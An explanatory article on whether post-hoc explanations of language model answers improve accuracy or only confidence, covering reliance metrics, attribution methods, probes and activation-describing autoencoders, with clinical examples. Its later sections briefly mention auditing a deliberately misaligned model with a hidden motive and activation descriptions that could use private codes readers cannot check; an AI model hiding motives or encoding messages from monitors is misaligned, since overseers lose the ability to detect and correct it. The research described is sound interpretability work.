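# Post-hoc explanations of language model answers: do they improve accuracy or only confidence?

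## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what counts as an improvement?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's answer that the same model or another tool produces afterward. Developers add these explanations to the output of large language models so that readers can judge whether to accept an answer. A doctor who accepts a wrong answer, for example, may harm a patient.

Suppose a woman with a urinary infection takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Her doctor asks a language model which of four antibiotics is most likely to cause dangerous bleeding. The model correctly answers option A, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The doctor might then see any of three kinds of explanation. A tool might shade the words of the question, dark for "warfarin" and the name of the antibiotic, pale for "urinary". The model might write the justification that the antibiotic slows the breakdown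 of warfarin in the liver, so warfarin builds up in the blood. Or the screen might show citations, such as a passage from a prescribing guideline and another from a textbook.

The shading displays an attribution, which is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. Tools compute these scores in several ways. Citations fit the definition a little awkwardly because, in many systems, a search step finds the passages first and the model uses them to write its answer. But the list linking the answer to particular passages comes with or after the answer, and the doctor relies on those links.

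Post-hoc explanations are needed because nobody can tell why a language model gave an answer by inspecting the model directly. A language model generates text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. Its predictions depend on billions of numerical parameters set during training, which do not form a chain of rules that a person could follow. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such systems with linear regressions and small decision trees, where a person can follow the steps from input to output without a secondary method to reconstruct them.

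### Transparent models and reasoning traces

Some critics think medicine should use only transparent models. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, it would be the model and the original would be unnecessary. That seems right, but an approximation can be wrong somewhere and still be good enough for the decision at hand. Hatherley and his co-authors add that people rely on human experts even though they too give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgments. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be verified. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which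 a language model weighs some words more than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model generates before its answer. Each new word depends on the text before it, so a trace can change the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. A trace is therefore not inherently post-hoc, although readers often treat it as an explanation. Researchers have to test whether a particular answer really depended on its trace.

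This distinction is harder to apply to products, because the text they show is often not the trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the visible "thinking" is a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the raw text, and the newest models show even the summary only if a developer requests it. Anthropic earlier showed Claude's raw thought process, citing trust as one reason. OpenAI also offers an optional summary but no access to the raw tokens, according to its *Reasoning models*, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts.

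In Anthropic's system, such a summary cannot have influenced the answer, because the reasoning model never receives it. This is true even if the summary appears on screen before the answer and so is not post-hoc in timing. Anthropic states that its summaries keep the key ideas, but a doctor reading one has no original to compare it with. The doctor is in much the same position as when reading a justification that the model wrote after answering.

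### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. It can be either without the other. Suppose the model in the warfarin case had learned in training to choose option A whatever the question, and A happened to be right. Its justification about the liver is sound pharmacology and would satisfy most doctors, but it would be unfaithful because the pharmacology played no part in the choice. If the screen had instead read "chose A because it was listed first", the explanation would have been faithful, but it would have given hardly any doctor a reason to accept the answer. It would also have been much more useful, because it would have prompted the doctor to look up the interaction.

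The faithfulness of an explanation is separate from the correctness of the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully describe the reasoning that led to it. They also note that plausibility depends on the reader, because technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept an explanation that a doctor can see is flawed.

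Medical expertise does not help in the same way with judging faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since nearly every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

Developers have more reason to work on plausibility than on faithfulness, because users notice plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly interfaces may increase plausibility and reduce faithfulness. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes the danger that a convincing but wrong explanation creates unsupported confidence.

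An unfaithful explanation can still help users. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the model works, but users do better with them because they find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, and the words accompany the right answers. A gain in users' performance is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, and the two have to be measured separately.

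### Three things that might improve

"Explanations improve accuracy" could mean that they make the model more accurate. Adding a justification or a highlighted word to a finished answer does not change the model's accuracy. Explaining can change it only by altering how the model produces the answer, for instance when a system fetches sources first. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology assistant of this kind. On 2,207 exam questions, retrieval raised the accuracy of the weakest of five models from 76.9% to 85.5%, but that of the strongest only from 92.7% to 93.0%.

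The statement could instead be about the reader, who makes the decision. In the same work, 46 physicians answered questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the answer without citations, so the effect of the citations can't be separated from the effect of the answer. Measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing readers who get only the answer with readers who get both the answer and the explanation.

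An explanation may instead only make the reader more confident. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define confidence as a person's degree of belief that their own decision is correct. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude towards the AI, and from reliance, which is behaviour and can be observed directly. A doctor can distrust an adviser and still follow the advice. Attitude and behaviour are related, but too loosely for a measure of one to replace a measure of the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

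### Measuring reliance

To measure how readers use AI advice, and not only how often they are right, Schemmer and colleagues have the reader answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. The first answer is needed to tell whether a wrong final decision came from the AI or would have happened anyway. They then calculate two rates, using only cases where either the reader's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

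Adoption of correct advice, called relative AI reliance (RAIR), is how often the reader switches to the AI's answer when the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right. Resistance to wrong advice, called relative self-reliance (RSR), is how often the reader keeps the right answer when the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

Suppose a reader works through 100 cases. At first, the reader and the AI are both right in 56 cases, only the AI is right in 24, only the reader is right in 14, and neither is right in 6. Assume the reader stays right in the cases where both were right and stays wrong in the cases where both were wrong.

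| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first (56 cases): right at the end | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right (24 cases): reader adopts its answer | 12 | 18 |
| Only the reader right (14 cases): reader keeps own answer | 10 | 4 |
| Neither right (6 cases): right at the end | 0 | 0 |
| **Right in total** | **78** | **78** |
| Adoption of correct advice | 50% | 75% |
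| Resistance to wrong advice | 71% | 29% |
| Agreement with the AI, outside the last 6 cases | 72 | 84 |
| Right answers given up for wrong ones | 4 | 10 |

Accuracy is unchanged because the explanation led to six more corrections but also six more harmful reversals. Someone who tracked only agreement would see it rise from 72 to 84 and might report that the explanation had made the tool more useful. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported such an agreement rate, which cannot show whether the reader was right to agree.

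False trust, the share of wrong answers among the AI answers that a reader accepts as correct, also rose. Excluding the last six cases, it went from 4 in 72 (5.6%) without the explanation to 10 in 84 (11.9%) with it.

The AI alone is right in 80 cases, so in both conditions the reader would have done slightly better by accepting all of its advice. To beat the AI, according to Schemmer and colleagues, the reader must reject more wrong advice than right advice. Here the reader rejects wrong advice in 10 cases and right advice in 12 without the explanation, and wrong advice in 4 cases and right advice in 6 with it.

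The cancelling depends on the mix of cases, which is a reason to be careful with any single accuracy figure. If the reader's two rates stay the same, but the AI alone is right in 30 cases and the reader alone in 8, the explanation leads to about 7.5 more correct decisions and about 3.4 more wrong ones. Accuracy rises by roughly four points because the AI is safer to follow in this mix, even though the reader is no better at telling good advice from bad.

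Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Chanda and colleagues expect it to appear as high adoption with resistance close to zero. Their physicians were well short of that, with adoption at 64.3% and resistance at 64.6%. Their average improved, but 23 right answers still became wrong, against 110 corrections. The reader in the table has moved towards the pattern of automation bias, but the rates don't show why. A doctor who stopped checking would produce the same numbers as one who checked carefully and was persuaded by a bad argument, and the two would need different remedies.

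Not all experiments show the trade-off in the table. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with help from an AI designed to be right half the time. Highlighting the influential words raised adoption of correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was borderline statistically significant, while resistance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, well within chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) matches the table more closely. Explanations that included examples were associated with higher adoption than explanations that only marked features, and with lower resistance than no explanation. Both intervals were wide and barely excluded zero.

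A score that combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong can rise simply because people follow a mostly correct adviser more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a detectable difference. The study found no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

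Measuring the two rates requires asking readers for a first answer, which may change their behaviour. People who have committed themselves could be harder to move, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered adoption of the AI's advice in their experiment. The rates also leave out every case where reader and AI agreed from the start. In some of those cases both are wrong, and an explanation can do harm without changing the reader's answer. For example, a doctor who already has the wrong diagnosis and then reads a fluent argument for it may see less reason to order another test.

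That kind of harm appears in calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. Suppose the reader in the table was 80% confident on average with the answer alone and 90% confident with the explanation. The reader was right 78% of the time in both cases, so their overconfidence grew from 2 percentage points to 12.

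## How do tools trace an answer back to the input or the model's internals?

Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Attribution tools usually take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its answer as the number to explain. If the answer has several tokens, the tool adds up their log-probabilities. It then alters the input, runs the model again and measures how much the number changes for the same answer. In the warfarin question, removing the word "warfarin" might lower the probability of option A from 0.95 to 0.60. The model would still choose A, but the drop shows that the word mattered.

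### Deleting words and passages

The simplest method is ablation, or occlusion, which removes one part at a time:

score of part i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the full input x. The method runs the model once on the full input and once more for each part.

Suppose a doctor asks a model about a patient with a headache, and the note may also mention fever and neck stiffness. The model's probability of meningitis depends on the note as follows. (Plain probabilities are easier to follow here than logarithms.)

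| Findings in the note | Probability of meningitis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Fever only | 0.15 |
| Neck stiffness only | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.85 |

Deleting fever from the full note lowers the probability by 0.50, and deleting neck stiffness instead lowers it by 0.70. These drops add up to 1.20, although the two findings together raised the probability by only 0.80. Either deletion also removes the findings' joint contribution, so ablation counts that contribution twice.

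Duplicated information causes the opposite error by making important text look unimportant. If a search step fetched two guideline passages that both warn about warfarin, removing either one changes almost nothing, because the other remains. Both score near zero, and a doctor might conclude that neither mattered. Removing them together would correct this. Testing every combination is practical for passages, since five passages have only 32 combinations, but not for the hundreds of words in a note.

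Passage ablation suits citations well because it tests whether the answer depended on the cited text. If the model gives the same answer with every passage removed, it probably learned the answer in training. The cited passages may still support the answer, but they did not produce it. A high ablation score also does not show that a passage is correct or applies to this patient.

Editing part of a prompt is sometimes more informative than deleting it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that edits a prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how often a behaviour recurs. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of values that a piece of code could return. After the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.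 The code worked exactly as before, so the original names had caused the error. An investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1–2.

Testing edits still requires guessing which ones to try, and this system used another language model for that. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured changes as ground truth because the accompanying written explanations may be partly wrong. A clinician can also test an edit by hand by correcting a doubtful finding and asking again, preferably more than once because answers vary between runs.

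### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies them to the parts of an input. It imagines adding the parts one by one in every possible order and averages how much each part changes the output when it arrives. For an input with d parts, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

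The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, where |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Two findings can come in only two orders. Fever raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.15 when it comes first, a gain of 0.10, and from 0.35 to 0.85 when it comes second, a gain of 0.50. Its score is the average, 0.30. Neck stiffness adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, so its score is 0.50. The two scores now sum to 0.80, exactly the rise in probability from neither finding to both.

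But the scores don't show how the findings work together. Fever alone adds 0.10 and neck stiffness alone adds 0.30. The remaining 0.40, half of the total rise, appears only when both are present. Shapley values split this 0.40 equally between the two scores. A different model, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85 in the same four situations, would have no joint effect but the same scores of 0.30 and 0.50.

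This could mislead a doctor who learns that the neck stiffness was a charting error. The doctor might subtract the symptom's score from 0.85 and expect a probability of 0.35, but the first model would give 0.15.

The size of the joint effect also depends on the scale. Fever alone triples the probability, and neck stiffness alone multiplies it by seven. Together they multiply it by 17, a little less than 3 × 7, so on the logarithmic scale that most tools use, their joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Saying that two findings "interact" in a model means little without giving the scale.

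Exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the parts, and each additional part doubles the number of subsets. Tools therefore sample some of the orders in which parts can be added, which introduces random error. The method also relies on the assumption that the model's output on a note with half its words missing is informative about its output on a normal note.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

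LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, usually by deleting random words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model g, typically a weighted sum of which words are present, and reports the weights as scores. The fit minimises

Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated fits.

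LIME assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the input. In the meningitis case, if all four versions of the note count equally, the scores are 0.30 for fever and 0.50 for neck stiffness, the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted line is off by 0.10 from the model's actual probability for every version, and it gives an impossible probability of −0.05 for a patient with neither finding. If "near" is defined more narrowly, so that LIME ignores the version with both findings deleted as too unlike the original, the scores become 0.50 and 0.70, even though the model is the same.

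Long clinical notes make this worse. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025), in *TT-XAI*, used 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, many longer than 6,000 tokens, and a model that predicted long hospital stays. Random deletions in such notes can produce ungrammatical text, and the scores then spread thinly over words with no clinical meaning. They therefore let LIME delete only extracted key phrases and clinical terms. To check the scores, they removed the top-ranked words in turn, since the predicted probability should fall quickly if those words drove the prediction.

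Restricting a tool to clinical terms can hide what the model relies on. If the model had learned to predict long stays from a ward's standard letterhead, the tool might never highlight the letterhead. The explanation would look more medical but omit the fact the doctor needed to know.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, so a tool can compute gradients for text. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as an empty or masked text, and moves in small steps to the real input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

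IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. The calculation requires access to the model's parameters, so a hospital that uses a model through a commercial service generally can't do it. The points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real text, but the method assumes the model's behaviour there is informative.

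Every attribution method has to replace what it removes with something, and in medicine a blank is rarely neutral. A model may treat a note that omits the neck examination differently from one that records a supple neck. The choice of replacement also changes what the attribution measures. Neck stiffness explains more of the meningitis answer than fever does when the comparison is a patient with neither finding, but fever explains all of it when the comparison is a patient with a stiff neck and no fever. Both attributions are correct, and a highlighted note seldom shows the doctor which comparison was used.

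The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table assumes a 200-word note, with each word treated as one part, and plausible settings.

| Method | Runs of the model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting each word | 201 | Words matter one at a time |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 | The model is nearly linear around this note |
| Shapley values, exact | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | Output on fragments of the note is meaningful |
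| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | About 20,000 | As above, and the sample is large enough |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50, each with a gradient | The baseline is neutral and the path informative |

### Unstable scores and explanatory inversion

LIME and sampled Shapley values can give different scores when rerun on the same note because each run draws different samples. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) warn in *LLMs for Explainable AI* that a slight change in the input can also alter a post-hoc explanation considerably while the prediction stays the same. A clinician who fixes a typo and sees the highlights move has good reason to discount them.

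Attributions can also fail in a way that is harder to notice, by depending more on the model's output than on how the input led to it. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this explanatory inversion. In effect, the tool works backwards from the answer to features that go with it.

To test whether tools highlight words that a model doesn't use, researchers trained a small language model to label sentences by whether they contained "apple" or "banana". After training, they inserted the word "peach" into 95% of the sentences with a positive label. The model had never learned to use "peach", so a sound tool should ignore it. Their measure of how closely SHAP's scores tracked the output rose from 7.4 to 46.0 on a scale of 100. For LIME, it rose only from 3.2 to 5.4. A clinical equivalent would be a tool that highlights "lumbar puncture ordered"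 in a note because the phrase accompanies the diagnosis of meningitis, even though the model did not use it.

Tan and colleagues also combine this measure with one of faithfulness into an overall inversion score, which for SHAP rose from 60.9 to 70.8. The high starting value is somewhat suspect, because a highlighted word scores well on their faithfulness measure only if masking it changes the output. In a sentence containing both "apple" and "banana", even perfect highlights would score badly. The increase is therefore better evidence than the absolute score. The model also had only two layers, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Their proposed correction changes the input slightly without changing the prediction, and shrinks any score that proves unstable. It reduced SHAP's inversion score with "peach" present from 70.8 to 61.6.

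### Why attention weights are disputed

Attention weights look like a cheap alternative, since the model computes them anyway. As Atakishiyev and colleagues set out, the model derives three lists of numbers from each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to get the weights, then uses the weights to mix the values:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. Bilal and colleagues describe these weights as built-in explanations, which might highlight "excellent service" in a restaurant review.

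A high weight may not mean that a token strongly influenced the answer. The weight determines how much of a value enters the mix, but the value may be tiny or irrelevant to the answer. A token with weight 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, less than the 0.20 from a token with weight 0.1 and a value of 2. Beyond the first layer, the numbers at the position of "stiffness" already contain information from other words, so a high weight there may not be about stiffness. A large model also has many layers, each with many sets of weights, and somebody has to decide which to display. The weights are still useful because they suggest where the model may have drawn information from, and an ablation can then test whether the answer depended on it.

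### Probes and sparse features

Other tools examine the model's activations instead of the input. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. Such work is still uncommon in medicine. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, found remarkably few studies of how the models reach their conclusions rather than how often they are right. One exception, *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, maps where five models process ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama3.3-70B, most of the medical processing happens in the first half of the layers. Such maps help researchers decide where to look, but they can't explain a particular answer.

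A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers test the probe on examples it hasn't seen. If it predicts well, the activation contains information about the label, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer. To check, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

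In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave two open models multiple-choice questions with hints, then reran the questions without the hints to see which answers had depended on them. A linear probe could detect from the models' activations whether the hint had caused the answer. A similar probe in a clinical tool might warn a doctor who had typed "I suspect meningitis" that the model was echoing the suggestion, but a probe trained on exam hints may not work on real consultations.

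A probe finds only what its designers chose to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody specified in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation from just a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than meaningful features, so the features have to be labeled afterward. A person or another model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name such as "neck stiffness". Developers then check how well the name predicts where the feature activates in new text. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this test can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely accompanies it.

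### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links features into a chain from the question to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, then traced how the features active on a given prompt raised or lowered one another's activity. They kept the original attention weights fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the model attended where it did.

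In the main medical case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances. The graph ran from the findings to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and from there to its other symptoms. The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active.

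Because the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model preferred to ask about decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder alternative. This result is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph alone. Some of their other checks are weaker because the intervention itself forces certain effects inside the model to agree with the graph, so they rely mainly on changes in the final output. Šekrst and Geld accept this approach as the best available standard, but note that the manipulated features still belong to the substitute.

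In a second case, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles probably has heart failure, and the model's answer was to ask about chest pain. Its written rationale listed acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, among the reasons. In the graph, features for that syndrome contributed to the answer "chest pain" but received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had responded to how dangerous one of them is. A doctor who knew this would treat the rationale as a general reminder about chest pain rather than an assessment of this patient.

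Such graphs are impractical to offer routinely, because each one takes skilled work to interpret and many give little insight. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

### Putting activations into words

The newest tools describe a model's activations in text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that take another model's activations and a question about them, and answer in ordinary language. But the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this by describing an activation without being asked a specific question.

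In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewarded closer matches. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

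The researchers also checked the texts against training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data that paired translated questions with untranslated replies, which would explain the behaviour. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a text about a planned rhyme and fed the difference back into the model, and the rhyme changed about half the time. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated auditors using the tool uncovered the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it.

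But the texts contain many false statements, including quotations that appear nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that it rose in three open models as reconstruction improved. The texts are more reliable on general themes than on details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are also more reliable. Anthropic itself reads the texts for themes and confirms findings by other methods. A safety team could use the texts this way to find leads, but a clinician with ten minutes to assess one patient could hardly do so.

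Good reconstruction doesn't show that a text is true. If the two copies consistently swapped the words "fever" and "rash", the second copy would rebuild every activation as well as before, but human readers would be misled. Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. In the accompanying experiments, the texts did poorly even though such private codes were not the main problem. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from similar false ones. For one model, using the NLA's text as evidence closed 12% of the gap between the score with shuffled evidence and a perfect score, and for the other it closed about 25%. Using the conversation itself closed 92–100%.

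Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims in NLA texts by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used this supervision throughout training, the texts became vague. None of their changes made the texts better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. However, Denamganaï's probe found this kind of information in two other models, whose NLA texts never mentioned the hint.

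In the broadest test of whether these tools explain behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's response. It worked either from the conversation alone or with help from activation oracles, NLAs or sparse features. None of the three improved its predictions, or those of models from OpenAI and Google. The tools' output usually described both the edited detail and the behaviour, but NLA texts explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the response. The researchers point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see whether the response changes. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether an answer depends on the neck stiffness can delete those two words and ask again.

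## How do language models write explanations, and does writing one improve the answer?

What a doctor can learn from a chatbot's explanation depends on the input the language model had received before writing it, and this input differs a good deal between systems. The prompts below all concern the woman on warfarin, and "[question]" stands for the full question with its four antibiotics.

| Arrangement | What the explaining model receives | Example prompt |
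|---|---|---|
| A model justifies its own answer | The question and its finished answer | "[question] Give the letter first, then justify it." |
| A second model justifies the answer | The question and another model's answer | "[question] The predicted answer is A. Explain why A is right." |
| A model reasons before answering | The question alone | "[question] Go through each antibiotic in turn, then give the letter." |
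| Another model summarises the reasoning | The finished reasoning trace | "Shorten this reasoning to 100 words: [trace]" |
| A search comes before the writing | The question and the passages found | "[question] Answer from these passages and cite them: [passages]" |
| A search comes after the writing | The finished answer and the passages found for it | "Attach the best supporting passage to each sentence: [answer] [passages]" |

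In the first arrangement, the model's answer becomes part of its input before it writes the justification. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same model might have answered differently. If it had happened to choose option C, it would most likely have defended C.

A second model that writes the explanation is further removed from the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model explain another's answers to hard exam problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, produced the answers. DeepSeek V3 received each question, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why that answer was correct. The instruction was the same for wrong answers, which made up half of those participants saw. V3 did not receive R1's reasoning trace, so it could only write a new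 argument for R1's answer.

Palod and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini condense R1's traces to under 250 words. In their published example, a calculus problem, R1 checks whether a symmetry rule always holds, derives it again and then applies it. The summary includes only the last step. A summary of a trace about warfarin could likewise omit that the model had switched back and forth between two antibiotics.

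Citations look the same whether the search came before or after the writing, but a search that runs afterwards looks for support and will often find some, even for a wrong answer. If the model had chosen ciprofloxacin, which also interacts with warfarin, though generally less strongly, the search would find genuine passages about that interaction. The doctor would then see a wrong answer with accurate references.

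The question here is how writing an explanation affects the model's answer. Whether the written reasons are the model's real ones is a separate question, as is how each format affects readers, such as the radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

### Why the order matters

Each token depends only on the text before it, which is why a reasoning trace can change the answer and a later justification cannot. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, write the two possible orders roughly as follows:

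Answer first: y ~ P(· | x, δ), then c ~ P(· | x, δ, y)

Reasoning first: c ~ P(· | x, δ), then y ~ P(· | x, δ, c)

Here x is the question, δ is the instruction, y is the answer and c is the explanation. The symbol ~ means that the model draws the text on the left from the probability distribution on the right. In the first line, the answer does not depend on c, so stopping the model as soon as it had printed "A" would not change the answer. In the second line, the answer depends on c, which can make it better or worse.

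Asking a model to justify its answer can affect the answer even when the justification comes afterward, because the instruction comes before both. Sin and colleagues tested 13 models on nine benchmarks, none of them a medical exam. They compared a plain request for the answer with a request to answer immediately and then justify it. The second request raised accuracy in 84.62% of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark, with a mean relative gain of 15.57%.

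The effect was usually smaller than that average suggests. Llama-3.1-8B went from 7.1% to 11.6% on a mathematics contest for schoolchildren, a relative gain of 63% but fewer than five more right answers per hundred questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the scores of six of the ten open models changed by less than one point.

The proposed explanation is that a model already computes information for later tokens while it produces the current one, so having to justify an answer affects how the model computes that answer. Asking for a summary after the answer instead worked less well, with accuracy on graduate-level science questions averaging 32.6%, compared with 35.9% for a justification. A developer who adds "then justify it" to a prompt may therefore see accuracy rise and credit the justifications, although the answers would be just as accurate if the justifications were deleted.

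*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) makes a similar distinction. It notes that most work on written explanations used them to improve the model's predictions, and it classes such explanations as intrinsic to the model rather than post-hoc.

A finished explanation can still improve a later answer if a developer uses it as an example in future prompts, trains the model on it, or asks the model to review it and answer again.

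### Explanations as examples and as training data

Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, used attribution scores to build examples for prompts. They took questions that a large model, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, had answered wrongly and kept the ones that a far smaller model, GPT-2, got wrong with the most confidence. They then used GPT-2's gradients to find the five words in each question that contributed most to the correct label. They put these words into a fixed sentence describing them as important clues to the answer. Each example consisted of the question, this sentence and the correct label. The prompt contained several examples followed by the new question.

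The seven tasks, none of them medical, included spotting sarcasm, judging causes, finding logical fallacies and classifying translation errors. The keywords raised average accuracy from 56.8% with ordinary examples to 67.2% for GPT-3, and from 60.8% to 72.7% for GPT-3.5. Examples with human-written reasoning steps reached only 58.0% and 62.9%. On school mathematics problems, the reasoning steps helped more than the keywords, raising accuracy from 22.7% to 43.5%, compared with 27.4% for the keywords.

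These gains are real evidence that feeding something back to the model can help, but only weak evidence that the explanations caused the improvement. When Krishna and colleagues attached keywords to randomly chosen examples, the averages were only 59.3% and 62.0%, barely above ordinary prompting. So most of the gain depended on choosing hard examples, and none of their comparisons used the hard examples without the keywords. Choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations also did worse than choosing those that GPT-2 got most confidently wrong.

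The keywords were odd explanations because they came from GPT-2, not the model that answered, and pointed to the correct label, not the one either model had chosen. On the sarcasm task, GPT-2 scored 47.2% even after extra training, below the 50% expected from guessing, yet GPT-3.5 rose from 75.0% to 91.6%. Almost all the reported sarcasm scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that the test set had 36 questions and that GPT-3.5 gained only six more correct answers.

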